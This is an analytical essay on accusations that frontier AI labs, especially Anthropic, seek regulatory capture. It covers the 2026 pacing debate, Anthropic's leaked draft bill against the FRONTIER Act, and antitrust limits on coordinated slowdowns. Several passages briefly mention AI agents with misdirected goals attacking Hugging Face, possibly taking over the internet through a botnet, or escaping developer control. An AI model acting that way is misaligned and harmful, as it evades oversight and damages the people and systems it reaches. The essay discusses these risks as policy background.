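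In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz put the number of signatures at 1,224, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. He quoted an early count of 546 signers at Anthropic, or 9.8% of the staff listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The signers included an unusual number of senior people.

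The 2023 extinction statement had asked for no particular policy. The 2026 statement made a request to a government, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That counts as lobbying, but for a capacity to act later. The text set no threshold or penalty and did not list the companies that a slowdown would bind, so readers could not tell from it which firms would gain.

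Many of the signers probably owned shares in their employers. A slowdown that preserved the companies' relative positions could protect the leaders' advantage, but it could also reduce the value of those shares, since investors had paid prices that assumed rapid growth.

### Baker, Sacks and Amodei

In August the technology investor Gavin Baker argued with Amodei on X. Amodei quoted him as presenting a choice between concentrating AI in the hands of "a chosen few companies and politicians" through regulation and distributing it widely. Baker also thanked an Anthropic employee for correcting a story about the company, but said serious people in Silicon Valley had believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Sacks was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture that month.

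Amodei called Baker's alternatives a false choice. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. Open weights help somewhat, he said, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips.

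He also made the checkable claim that Anthropic designs its proposals to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and to give their smaller rivals an advantage. His four examples were SB 53, SB 1047, the federal testing Anthropic had recommended, and the pacing statement.

### Whether Anthropic's proposals favour challengers

SB 53 is the best evidence for his position. He said it completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. That is slightly wrong, because companies below that threshold that train very large models are still subject to the law's lighter duties.

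SB 1047 is a weaker example. Amodei said that its threshold was lower and that Anthropic had objected to it. But the two thresholds measure different things. SB 1047's $100 million threshold was the cost of training one model, so a start-up with no revenue could have exceeded it. The bill would also have made open releases riskier. Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove the section on uniform prices, which might have helped start-ups.

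Amodei said Anthropic wanted federal tests to be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind the frontier. Whether that helps challengers depends on how officials define the frontier. If every model trained with more than 10^26 operations needs the full tests, a company using 2 × 10^26 operations has the same duties as a leader using five times as many. If only models close to the current best need them, the smaller company is exempt until it has nearly caught up. Amodei's description in August suggests a moving frontier, but the computing-power threshold in his June essay seems closer to a fixed one.

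He also supported testing open-weight models once they came closer to the frontier. Challengers would then lose their advantage at about the time they became serious rivals. That timing is reasonable if more capable models are more dangerous, but it makes his claim much less reassuring to a company hoping to overtake Anthropic.

His last example was pacing, which, at least in the version Anthropic preferred, would restrain the best models but not companies that were catching up. If a leader one year ahead slowed to half its former speed, a follower still moving at full speed would draw level in two years. Pacing would thus help competitors catch up, which is the opposite of a moat. But once level, the follower would have to slow down too, so nobody could easily pass the original leader. A company that feared falling behind might accept that bargain. The employees' statement, however, mentions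 "frontier-wide progress" and does not exempt followers.

Amodei's account changed within weeks. In August he wrote that this kind of pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". In September he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have meant that no lab would lose ground to another lab that was also slowing down. But keeping the American lead requires holding back the Chinese developers who publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and the controls he wanted on chips and distillation would do that. His claim that such measures hurt the frontier labs and help challengers is mostly true of SB 53, unproven for pacing, and hard to accept for the chip and distillation controls.

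### Amodei's September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with equally misdirected goals could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

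He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. He argued that even an extra year or two would now be valuable. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, but he did not propose to halt training.

His plan had three parts. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, as Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent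 access to the company*. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman made a similar commitment within a day, and Musk responded favourably.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race, had recorded two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. He asked whether the industry should police itself, which is a fair question even if Amodei was sincere. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Lowe Doescher (2026) went further and argued that Anthropic needed AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating. At most, this shows a motive, which by Carpenter and Moss's standard is poor evidence of capture.

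### Sacks's reply

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He said they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he accused the companies of pretending antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker.

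The antitrust charge was based on a real request by Amodei, but the request was milder than Sacks made it sound. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that its author said Claude had mostly written, quoted Amodei as saying that for antitrust reasons it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least enable these discussions." He was asking the government to mediate talks, not to suspend antitrust law, although some of the limits he wanted might well have needed an exemption.

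Sacks added that if the companies insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." That treats any lab's request for regulation as proof of a corrupt purpose. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had orchestrated Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

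His preference for liability is easier to defend. Companies would pay for the harm their products did, and a start-up wouldn't need anyone's permission to enter the market. A new European law will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But liability applies after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Liability isn't obviously better for open models either, as the dispute over it in SB 1047 showed.

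### METR's independence

Sacks also said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." The accusation matters because Amodei's plan depends on outsiders who can tell whether a company is keeping its promises.

SE Gyges made the most detailed version of the complaint, arguing that METR has too few staff and only has authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR had disclosed that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some AI lab employees. Gyges compared METR with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

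Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors work for the government and banks can't dismiss them. A law could give METR, or another evaluator, the same protection, but it would not remove METR's social ties to Anthropic, and it would also give METR power over Anthropic's competitors. An evaluator that was too lenient with Anthropic and strict with Meta could greatly strengthen Anthropic's position, so the ties would matter more under a compulsory system than a voluntary one.

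METR's later conduct partly answers Sacks. In October it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk from Anthropic's own models, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have had little reason to write that, particularly weeks before the company's stock market debut. But METR will face a harder test when it has to recommend delaying a profitable model.

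### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors simply agree to fix prices or limit output, courts generally condemn the agreement without considering its justification. For most other kinds of cooperation, courts weigh the effects on competition. In a comment to the federal antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

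By that standard, labs could probably share safety research or develop a common test for biological risk. They would face much more legal risk if they agreed to delay their models or cap the computing power they used, because each would be promising its competitors to produce less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem in June, after Anthropic's research institute suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

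Good intentions would be a weak antitrust defence for AI labs that agreed to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers' alleged purpose was the opposite of the AI labs', but they too were accused of agreeing with competitors to develop a technology more slowly. Francis (2025) argues in *Post-Profit Antitrust* that coordination for purposes other than profit, such as protecting the environment, can do the same harm as an ordinary violation.

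Motive makes little difference to what labs gain by agreeing to slow down. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to release new models half as often, each might save $5 billion without losing customers to the other, and both could keep charging for their older models. They would save the same amount if they had agreed purely out of fear. A lab that slowed down alone would also save $5 billion, but it might lose its customers.

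Like a cartel, a pacing agreement would also have to catch members who cheated and deal with outsiders who undercut it. Catching cheats would require inspectors, which is why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment. Sacks's word "cartel" therefore describes the structure quite well, even if it is unfair about the purpose. It also makes his own advice rather odd, because if the two leading companies agreed not to build a product, they would be taking the legal risk that he accused them of inventing. Each could lawfully stop on its own, but the employees had said that competition made this very difficult.

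The government could remove the legal risk in several ways, though an official's presence at the talks would not be enough. If Congress set the limits itself, companies would only be obeying the law. Congress could also exempt certain agreements. The Defense Production Act, for example, already gives companies an antitrust defence for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The Justice Department could say in advance that it did not intend to challenge a plan, but that would not stop a state or a private company from suing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses both legislation and guidance from regulators.

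Asking for such a law is legal. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, whatever their motive. Antitrust law is therefore a poor defence against capture through legislation. Official approval does not prevent capture either, since the Civil Aeronautics Board lawfully kept new airlines out of the market. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed its own way to organise safety talks.

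### Who would lose from a slowdown

The opponents of pacing had at least as much money at stake as its supporters. Nvidia sells chips to competing AI companies, so it would probably sell fewer if they all slowed down. On the day of the employees' statement, Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone access to powerful AI would protect people from control by a few companies and governments. That may be true, but it also suits Meta, because strict testing would make it hard for the company to release open models. Zhao nevertheless signed the statement as Meta's chief scientist, which is some evidence that his concern was sincere.

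Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market depended on optimism about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. Baker and Sacks both invest in technology, and a general slowdown could hurt such investments. Anthropic's investors could also lose, since a company that limits the pace of its best models may grow more slowly. Critics who infer Amodei's motives from what he might gain should apply the same reasoning to the people who want the race to continue.

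### The White House accord and the November essay

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord can't keep a competitor out of the market, so it doesn't support the outcome claim. It is closer to the self-regulation that had worried Karpf.

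Amodei kept asking for legislation. In November, after an Anthropic-drafted bill leaked, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. By then Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps towards the principles, at its own expense and without binding any rival.

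## Anthropic's leaked draft bill, October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Critics had accused the company for years of wanting strict rules, but AI safety advocates, some of whom had backed the same California law as Anthropic, complained that this bill was too weak and attributed its weakness to the company's business interests.

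The 37-page draft is unfinished. In *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, Rijo (2026) reported that the findings section is empty, many penalties and time limits are blank or in brackets, and Anthropic's name appears nowhere in the text. The company has since acknowledged the draft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", the plan it had published with Amodei's June essay.

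### When the government could stop a model

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

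The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers that a company must plan for and disclose. The draft instead uses them to set the point before which the government cannot intervene, and the word "imminent" moves that point later. If tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody was known to be trying, the risk would be foreseeable. The developer could still argue that it wasn't imminent until a particular person set out to use the model, which might be months after release. A court might read the word more broadly, but officials couldn't count on that.

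Anthropic's June plan also counted automated AI research among the catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. The draft covers such research elsewhere but does not include it among the grounds for blocking a model.

To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a single federal court in Washington, where a judge would decide whether to suspend it for an initial 45 days. Outside evaluators registered with the department would assess models every 180 days. The lab could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

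The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and of similar laws in New York and Illinois. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection.

### The FRONTIER Act

The critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members of the House (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, says that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan. In September the bill was still with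 the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The two texts have more in common than the criticism suggested. They use the same casualty and damage figures and the same 72-hour deadline, and they preempt state disclosure and auditing laws in much the same way. Both require an imminent risk before anyone can halt a model. They differ mainly in who holds the power to act and who can change the rules later.

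| Provision | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Test for the heaviest duties | $500 million in revenue | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Who can halt a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce |
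| Length of the first order | 45 days | 45 days |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from Commerce |
| Federal standards for evaluators and safety plans | No power to set them | Commerce must set them within 180 days |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed | Not expressly removed |

The bills differ most clearly on emergency power: under FRONTIER, a dangerous model could go offline before anyone argued about it, whereas under Anthropic's draft the argument would come first. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), FRONTIER would let the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination that the risk was imminent. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too close. A final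 order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

FRONTIER also gives Commerce wider grounds for acting, including help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

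The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has much tighter rules for evaluators. An evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Commerce would have to revoke its licence if models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator would therefore risk its business by being too lenient. The developer hires the evaluator under both bills, so the licence probably matters more than who pays.

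FRONTIER has weaknesses of its own. Its test for a company's precautions is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. Commerce could raise the computing-power threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller models dangerous.

### What the advocates objected to

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, made the fullest case against the draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). He wrote that the text read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns," and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop.

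His argument rested partly on the draft's instructions to the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could consider that harm anyway, since the government would have to prove a catastrophic risk to get an order at all, but the drafting still favoured the developer.

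The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this provision was why an order would be harder to get than under existing law. At present a state could pass a law letting its attorney general halt a dangerous model, or a judge might grant an injunction under general state law. FRONTIER makes its own procedure the only one for federal officials acting on an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not expressly bar either of these state-law options.

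Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that, without licences or standards, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on payments tied to a result would not prevent this, because a lab that disliked one evaluator's findings could hire another next time. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

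Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, objected that the draft displaced state safety laws without creating a federal system "that can evolve in time." Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. But Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

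Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose safety law the draft would have displaced, also criticized it. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, which Encode had sponsored. Neither Bores nor Encode had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, but both were defending their own legislation and so were likely to notice the draft's faults.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that members of Congress had asked what the June plan would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new for the company to have worked out how to turn them into law.

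Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". He added that some members would not pass a bill without preemption. The history of FRONTIER supports that claim, since Obernolte had been seeking preemption long before Anthropic's draft appeared. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's text went further than Obernolte's by barring states from suspending models. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

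He said the company wanted a court to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, but that this power was substantial and "should be guarded against abuse." He compared it to existing procedures for urgent dangers in workplaces. He agreed that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and said the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls in place.

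He defended the casualty and damage figures as the ones California uses, but thought it was probably time to reconsider them. This complaint applies about as much to FRONTIER, which uses the same figures. Mowshowitz agreed that the figures had always been a compromise between worried people and the industry, and argued that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face had since changed the balance of power.

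Mowshowitz thought that asking for so little in September, after a summer of alarming incidents, was a bad sign, because lawmakers would treat the draft as a starting point and bargain down from it. He also thought the workplace comparison did not help Anthropic's case. Under American workplace safety law, the government does go to court, but the court can issue a temporary order of up to five days without first notifying the employer. A dangerous workplace also cannot cause an irreversible catastrophe on the scale Anthropic warns about.

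Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December. The principles in Amodei's November essay would go well beyond the leaked text. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that his proposals had been poorly received outside the company.

### Fear of political abuse

The obvious background to Cimino's remark about abuse was the Pentagon dispute and the export controls that had forced Anthropic to suspend two models. Hashim called the draft the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now focused on protecting itself. He quoted Mowshowitz's earlier comment that Anthropic seemed "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

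The best argument for the draft is the risk of political abuse under FRONTIER, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for Anthropic. The Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure, so a hostile administration could use FRONTIER to suspend a company's best model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, then follow with a 90-day order. Even if a court eventually overturned the orders, the company might have lost customers to its rivals and spent months behind in a fast-moving market. The threat of an order might be enough to win concessions. Smaller labs would be more exposed than Anthropic because they have fewer lawyers and less cash.

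But a delay of even a few days could be disastrous if a model had escaped its developer's control or someone was using it to build a weapon. Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He pointed out that officials had already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5 without a settled procedure. He also noted that the evaluator, which the lab would choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the lab, so Commerce could struggle to build the case a judge would require.

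The two concerns seem easier to reconcile than either bill suggests. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model for a week but require the department to persuade a judge before the week ended. That would limit what a vindictive official could do without leaving the public unprotected while lawyers prepared their case.

### Strict rules or weak rules

Andreessen, Ng, LeCun and Sacks had all accused AI companies of seeking strict rules to exclude rivals. The critics of the leaked draft instead accused Anthropic of seeking weak rules for itself. The two strategies would produce very different bills, but either would be capture if the company deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss call the second kind corrosive capture.

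A lab trying to keep out competitors should want entry to be expensive. It would ask for mandatory licences before training or release, strict audits with high fixed costs, and a powerful regulator that could reject newcomers. It would also welcome rules that officials could tighten over time, particularly if it expected to advise them. A lab that mainly wanted to be left alone should ask for a regulator with a high burden of proof and no power to write new rules, free choice of evaluators, and protection from stricter state laws.

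The leaked text fits the second description much better. Self-certified evaluators would make compliance cheaper for every covered company, including Anthropic's competitors. The demanding court procedure would protect OpenAI or a start-up as much as Anthropic. None of the criticized provisions would stop a rival from training a competing model.

The coverage rules are a partial exception. Anthropic (2026) had recommended in June that the law cover any developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft kept the computing and revenue figures. A challenger that earns $600 million a year from AI, has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, and trained its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations would need outside evaluations under Anthropic's thresholds but would have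 no duties under FRONTIER. If it then trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, FRONTIER would require a safety plan and an annual audit, but not the continuing assessment required of the largest companies.

The lower threshold is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim in August that Anthropic designs its proposals to give smaller rivals an advantage. Anthropic gave a safety reason for it in June, which is that dangerous models may need less computing power as methods improve. An evaluation from the cheapest available auditor would also be very unlikely to drive a company with $600 million in revenue out of the market. Advocates of the moat theory would have to explain why Anthropic extended its rules to more rivals and then made them so easy to satisfy.

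Other reports from 2026 give mixed evidence about Anthropic's aims. In July, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report cited by the market news service Newsquawk. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models, which matches the leaked draft. But it also pushed for mandatory public disclosure of the risks from its own systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that the company disagreed with other technology companies over a state proposal for independent evaluations every four months. A company that wanted no rules would not have asked for disclosure or circulated a bill requiring regular evaluations of its own models.

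The draft is better evidence of lobbying than anything available about Altman in 2023, because it contains the exact provisions that Anthropic put in front of lawmakers. It shows deliberate action by the company, which Carpenter and Moss found hard to document even for the airlines, but it does not show that policy changed, since Congress has not adopted the text. It is also unclear what the text should be compared with. It is weaker than FRONTIER on most of the points that matter in an emergency. Compared with having no federal law, it would add compulsory evaluations but remove some state powers, and whether the public would gain depends on how likely the states were to use those powers.

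Fear of the administration is a rival explanation, but it explains some provisions better than others. It explains the court procedure very well, and it can also explain why Anthropic would not want Commerce to write rules, since a hostile department could aim them at one company. It does much less to explain the lack of real standards for evaluators, because Congress could have set minimum qualifications in the bill without giving any official new discretion. It hardly explains the ban on state action, because California had not been retaliating against Anthropic. On those two points, the more natural explanation is that the company wanted lighter and more predictable obligations. If the revised draft keeps the judge but adds real standards for evaluators and returns power to the states, the charge of self-interest will look weaker than it did in October.

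## How far the accusation spread

Eight months after Andreessen's essay, a committee of the British House of Lords warned about regulatory capture in AI. An American vice-president later made the same charge, as did columnists on the left and right and campaigners who wanted much stricter rules than the labs did. Few of these people did more than repeat the charge, and those who changed policy usually gave other reasons.

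### Legislators and officials

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published on 2 February, recommends guarding against capture. The committee called the risk "real and growing", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It did not accuse anyone of lying. It noted that developers of open and closed models each wanted rules that suited them, and worried that officials who relied on industry for expertise would adopt industry's views without noticing. Its remedies included technical training for officials, outside criticism of draft policies, public consultation on proposed standards, and checks on how new rules would affect competition.

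The committee also shared some of the accusers' doubts about catastrophe. It thought an existential disaster was unlikely within a decade and complained that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", in a statement quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. The safeguards against capture would be useful even if she was wrong about the risks, because a government that feared extinction would depend even more on the labs' expertise.

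Ministers did not do what Stowell wanted. On 2 May 2024 she wrote to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asking the government to make market competition "an explicit policy objective", Wired-Gov reported. She also criticised the government's lack of action to protect public bodies from capture, according to Computer Weekly. When the Lords debated the report that November, Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government, and Stowell was still asking for the same objective (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024).

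The American politician J. D. Vance made the accusation twice. On 11 July 2024, as a senator from Ohio, he told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI that the heads of large technology companies often described terrible dangers and asked Congress to regulate quickly. He worried that the resulting rules would help those companies instead of consumers. In February 2025, as vice-president, he told an international AI summit in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

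Vance's question is sensible, and Carpenter and Moss would ask it too, but he did not name a company or a provision on either occasion. By the time he spoke in Paris, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the most important American safety bill of the previous year. Much of his speech attacked European technology laws, which he said were especially costly for small firms. The largest American companies disliked those laws too, so he was warning governments against helping incumbents while asking them to remove rules that the incumbents wanted removed. Vance had been a venture capitalist before entering politics, and Andreessen had invested in his fund.

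Senator Ted Cruz went further than Vance by using his office to investigate, which put pressure on safety advocates but not on any lab. He sent letters to RAND and four federal agencies in 2024, and that November he wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI policy. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that had dealt with American policymakers, should have registered as a foreign agent.

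In 2025, as chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz led the Senate effort for a moratorium on state AI laws. That September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. He argued for both mainly as ways to promote innovation and compete with China. Neither was well designed to stop large companies from capturing their regulators. A moratorium would have freed OpenAI and Anthropic from state AI laws along with everyone else, and a large company with good lawyers may be better at getting a waiver than a start-up.

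### Critics who wanted stricter rules

AI ethics researchers made their own version of the complaint before Altman testified or Andreessen wrote his essay. At the end of March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They objected that it focused on hypothetical future systems while companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology executives should not make the important decisions, and they wanted the law to force companies to disclose their training data. This version of the accusation therefore did not come from Silicon Valley investors, although they later made a similar one.

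The British summit brought the two groups closer. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Trade unions and digital rights groups, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, organised it. The signatories complained that the summit excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it concentrated on remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. As examples of harm, they cited people losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly refused a loan.

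Mozilla organised a second letter, which appeared the next day. Its signatories, including LeCun and Ng, argued that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition, and that openness could make AI safer. This letter was mainly about open models, while the first was about who was included in the discussion. Someone could agree with both, but they would lead to different laws. A duty to prove that a hiring algorithm is fair, for example, would do nothing to protect open weights.

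Three American groups, the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had already set out a fuller programme, "Zero Trust AI Governance", in August 2023. They assumed that companies would act in their own interest and that voluntary promises would fail. They wanted the government to enforce existing laws, ban some uses of AI outright, make companies prove that their systems were not harmful, and stop the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI services.

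Unlike the investors' version, this position would put small companies at a disadvantage, because companies would have to pay to prove their products safe before selling them, and large companies could pay more easily. As Peltzman observed about drug approval, that is true no matter who wrote the rule. The ban on cloud companies owning AI services would partly address this problem, because it would target concentration directly instead of relying on light regulation to produce competitors. But it would not lower the cost of the proof, so the groups' proposal would still need to include an exemption for small developers or public help with their testing.

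### Columnists and rival executives

Three columns from the summer and autumn of 2026 made much the same diagnosis of Anthropic and recommended different treatments.

The earliest was by Eric Miller, who advises on technology and regulation in Washington. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, published in the Washington Examiner on 24 July 2026, he argued that Amodei's proposals would "entrench Anthropic" by restricting open models, imposing complex compliance rules, and controlling chip exports. He compared this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could get through it. Miller wanted small developers to be free of such burdens, but he did not say what the government should do if one of them built a dangerous model.

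Miller's argument about open models is the strongest, for the reasons that came up over SB 1047. His argument about compliance is weaker. He wrote that a start-up with ten people could not cope with rules on Anthropic's scale, but Anthropic's June plan covered only developers with very large AI revenue or research spending. His point about chips hardly supports the charge. He thought export controls had driven China to build a fiercely competitive chip industry, which would make them a poor way to protect Anthropic from Chinese rivals.

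On the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) appeared in the New Republic on 16 September under the heading "Regulatory Capture". Noah called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He and Miller could agree completely about why the labs were asking for rules and still take opposite sides on almost any AI bill.

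Two days later the conservative commentator Erick Erickson published a column, mostly written by Claude, in The Patriot Post. He objected that Amodei's essay left out product liability. Liability grows with the harm a product does, he argued, while audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb. He also described what he saw as a campaign, in which investors in Anthropic funded the groups that promoted Coxon's resignation, and experts from non-profits with the same donors would advise any new agency.

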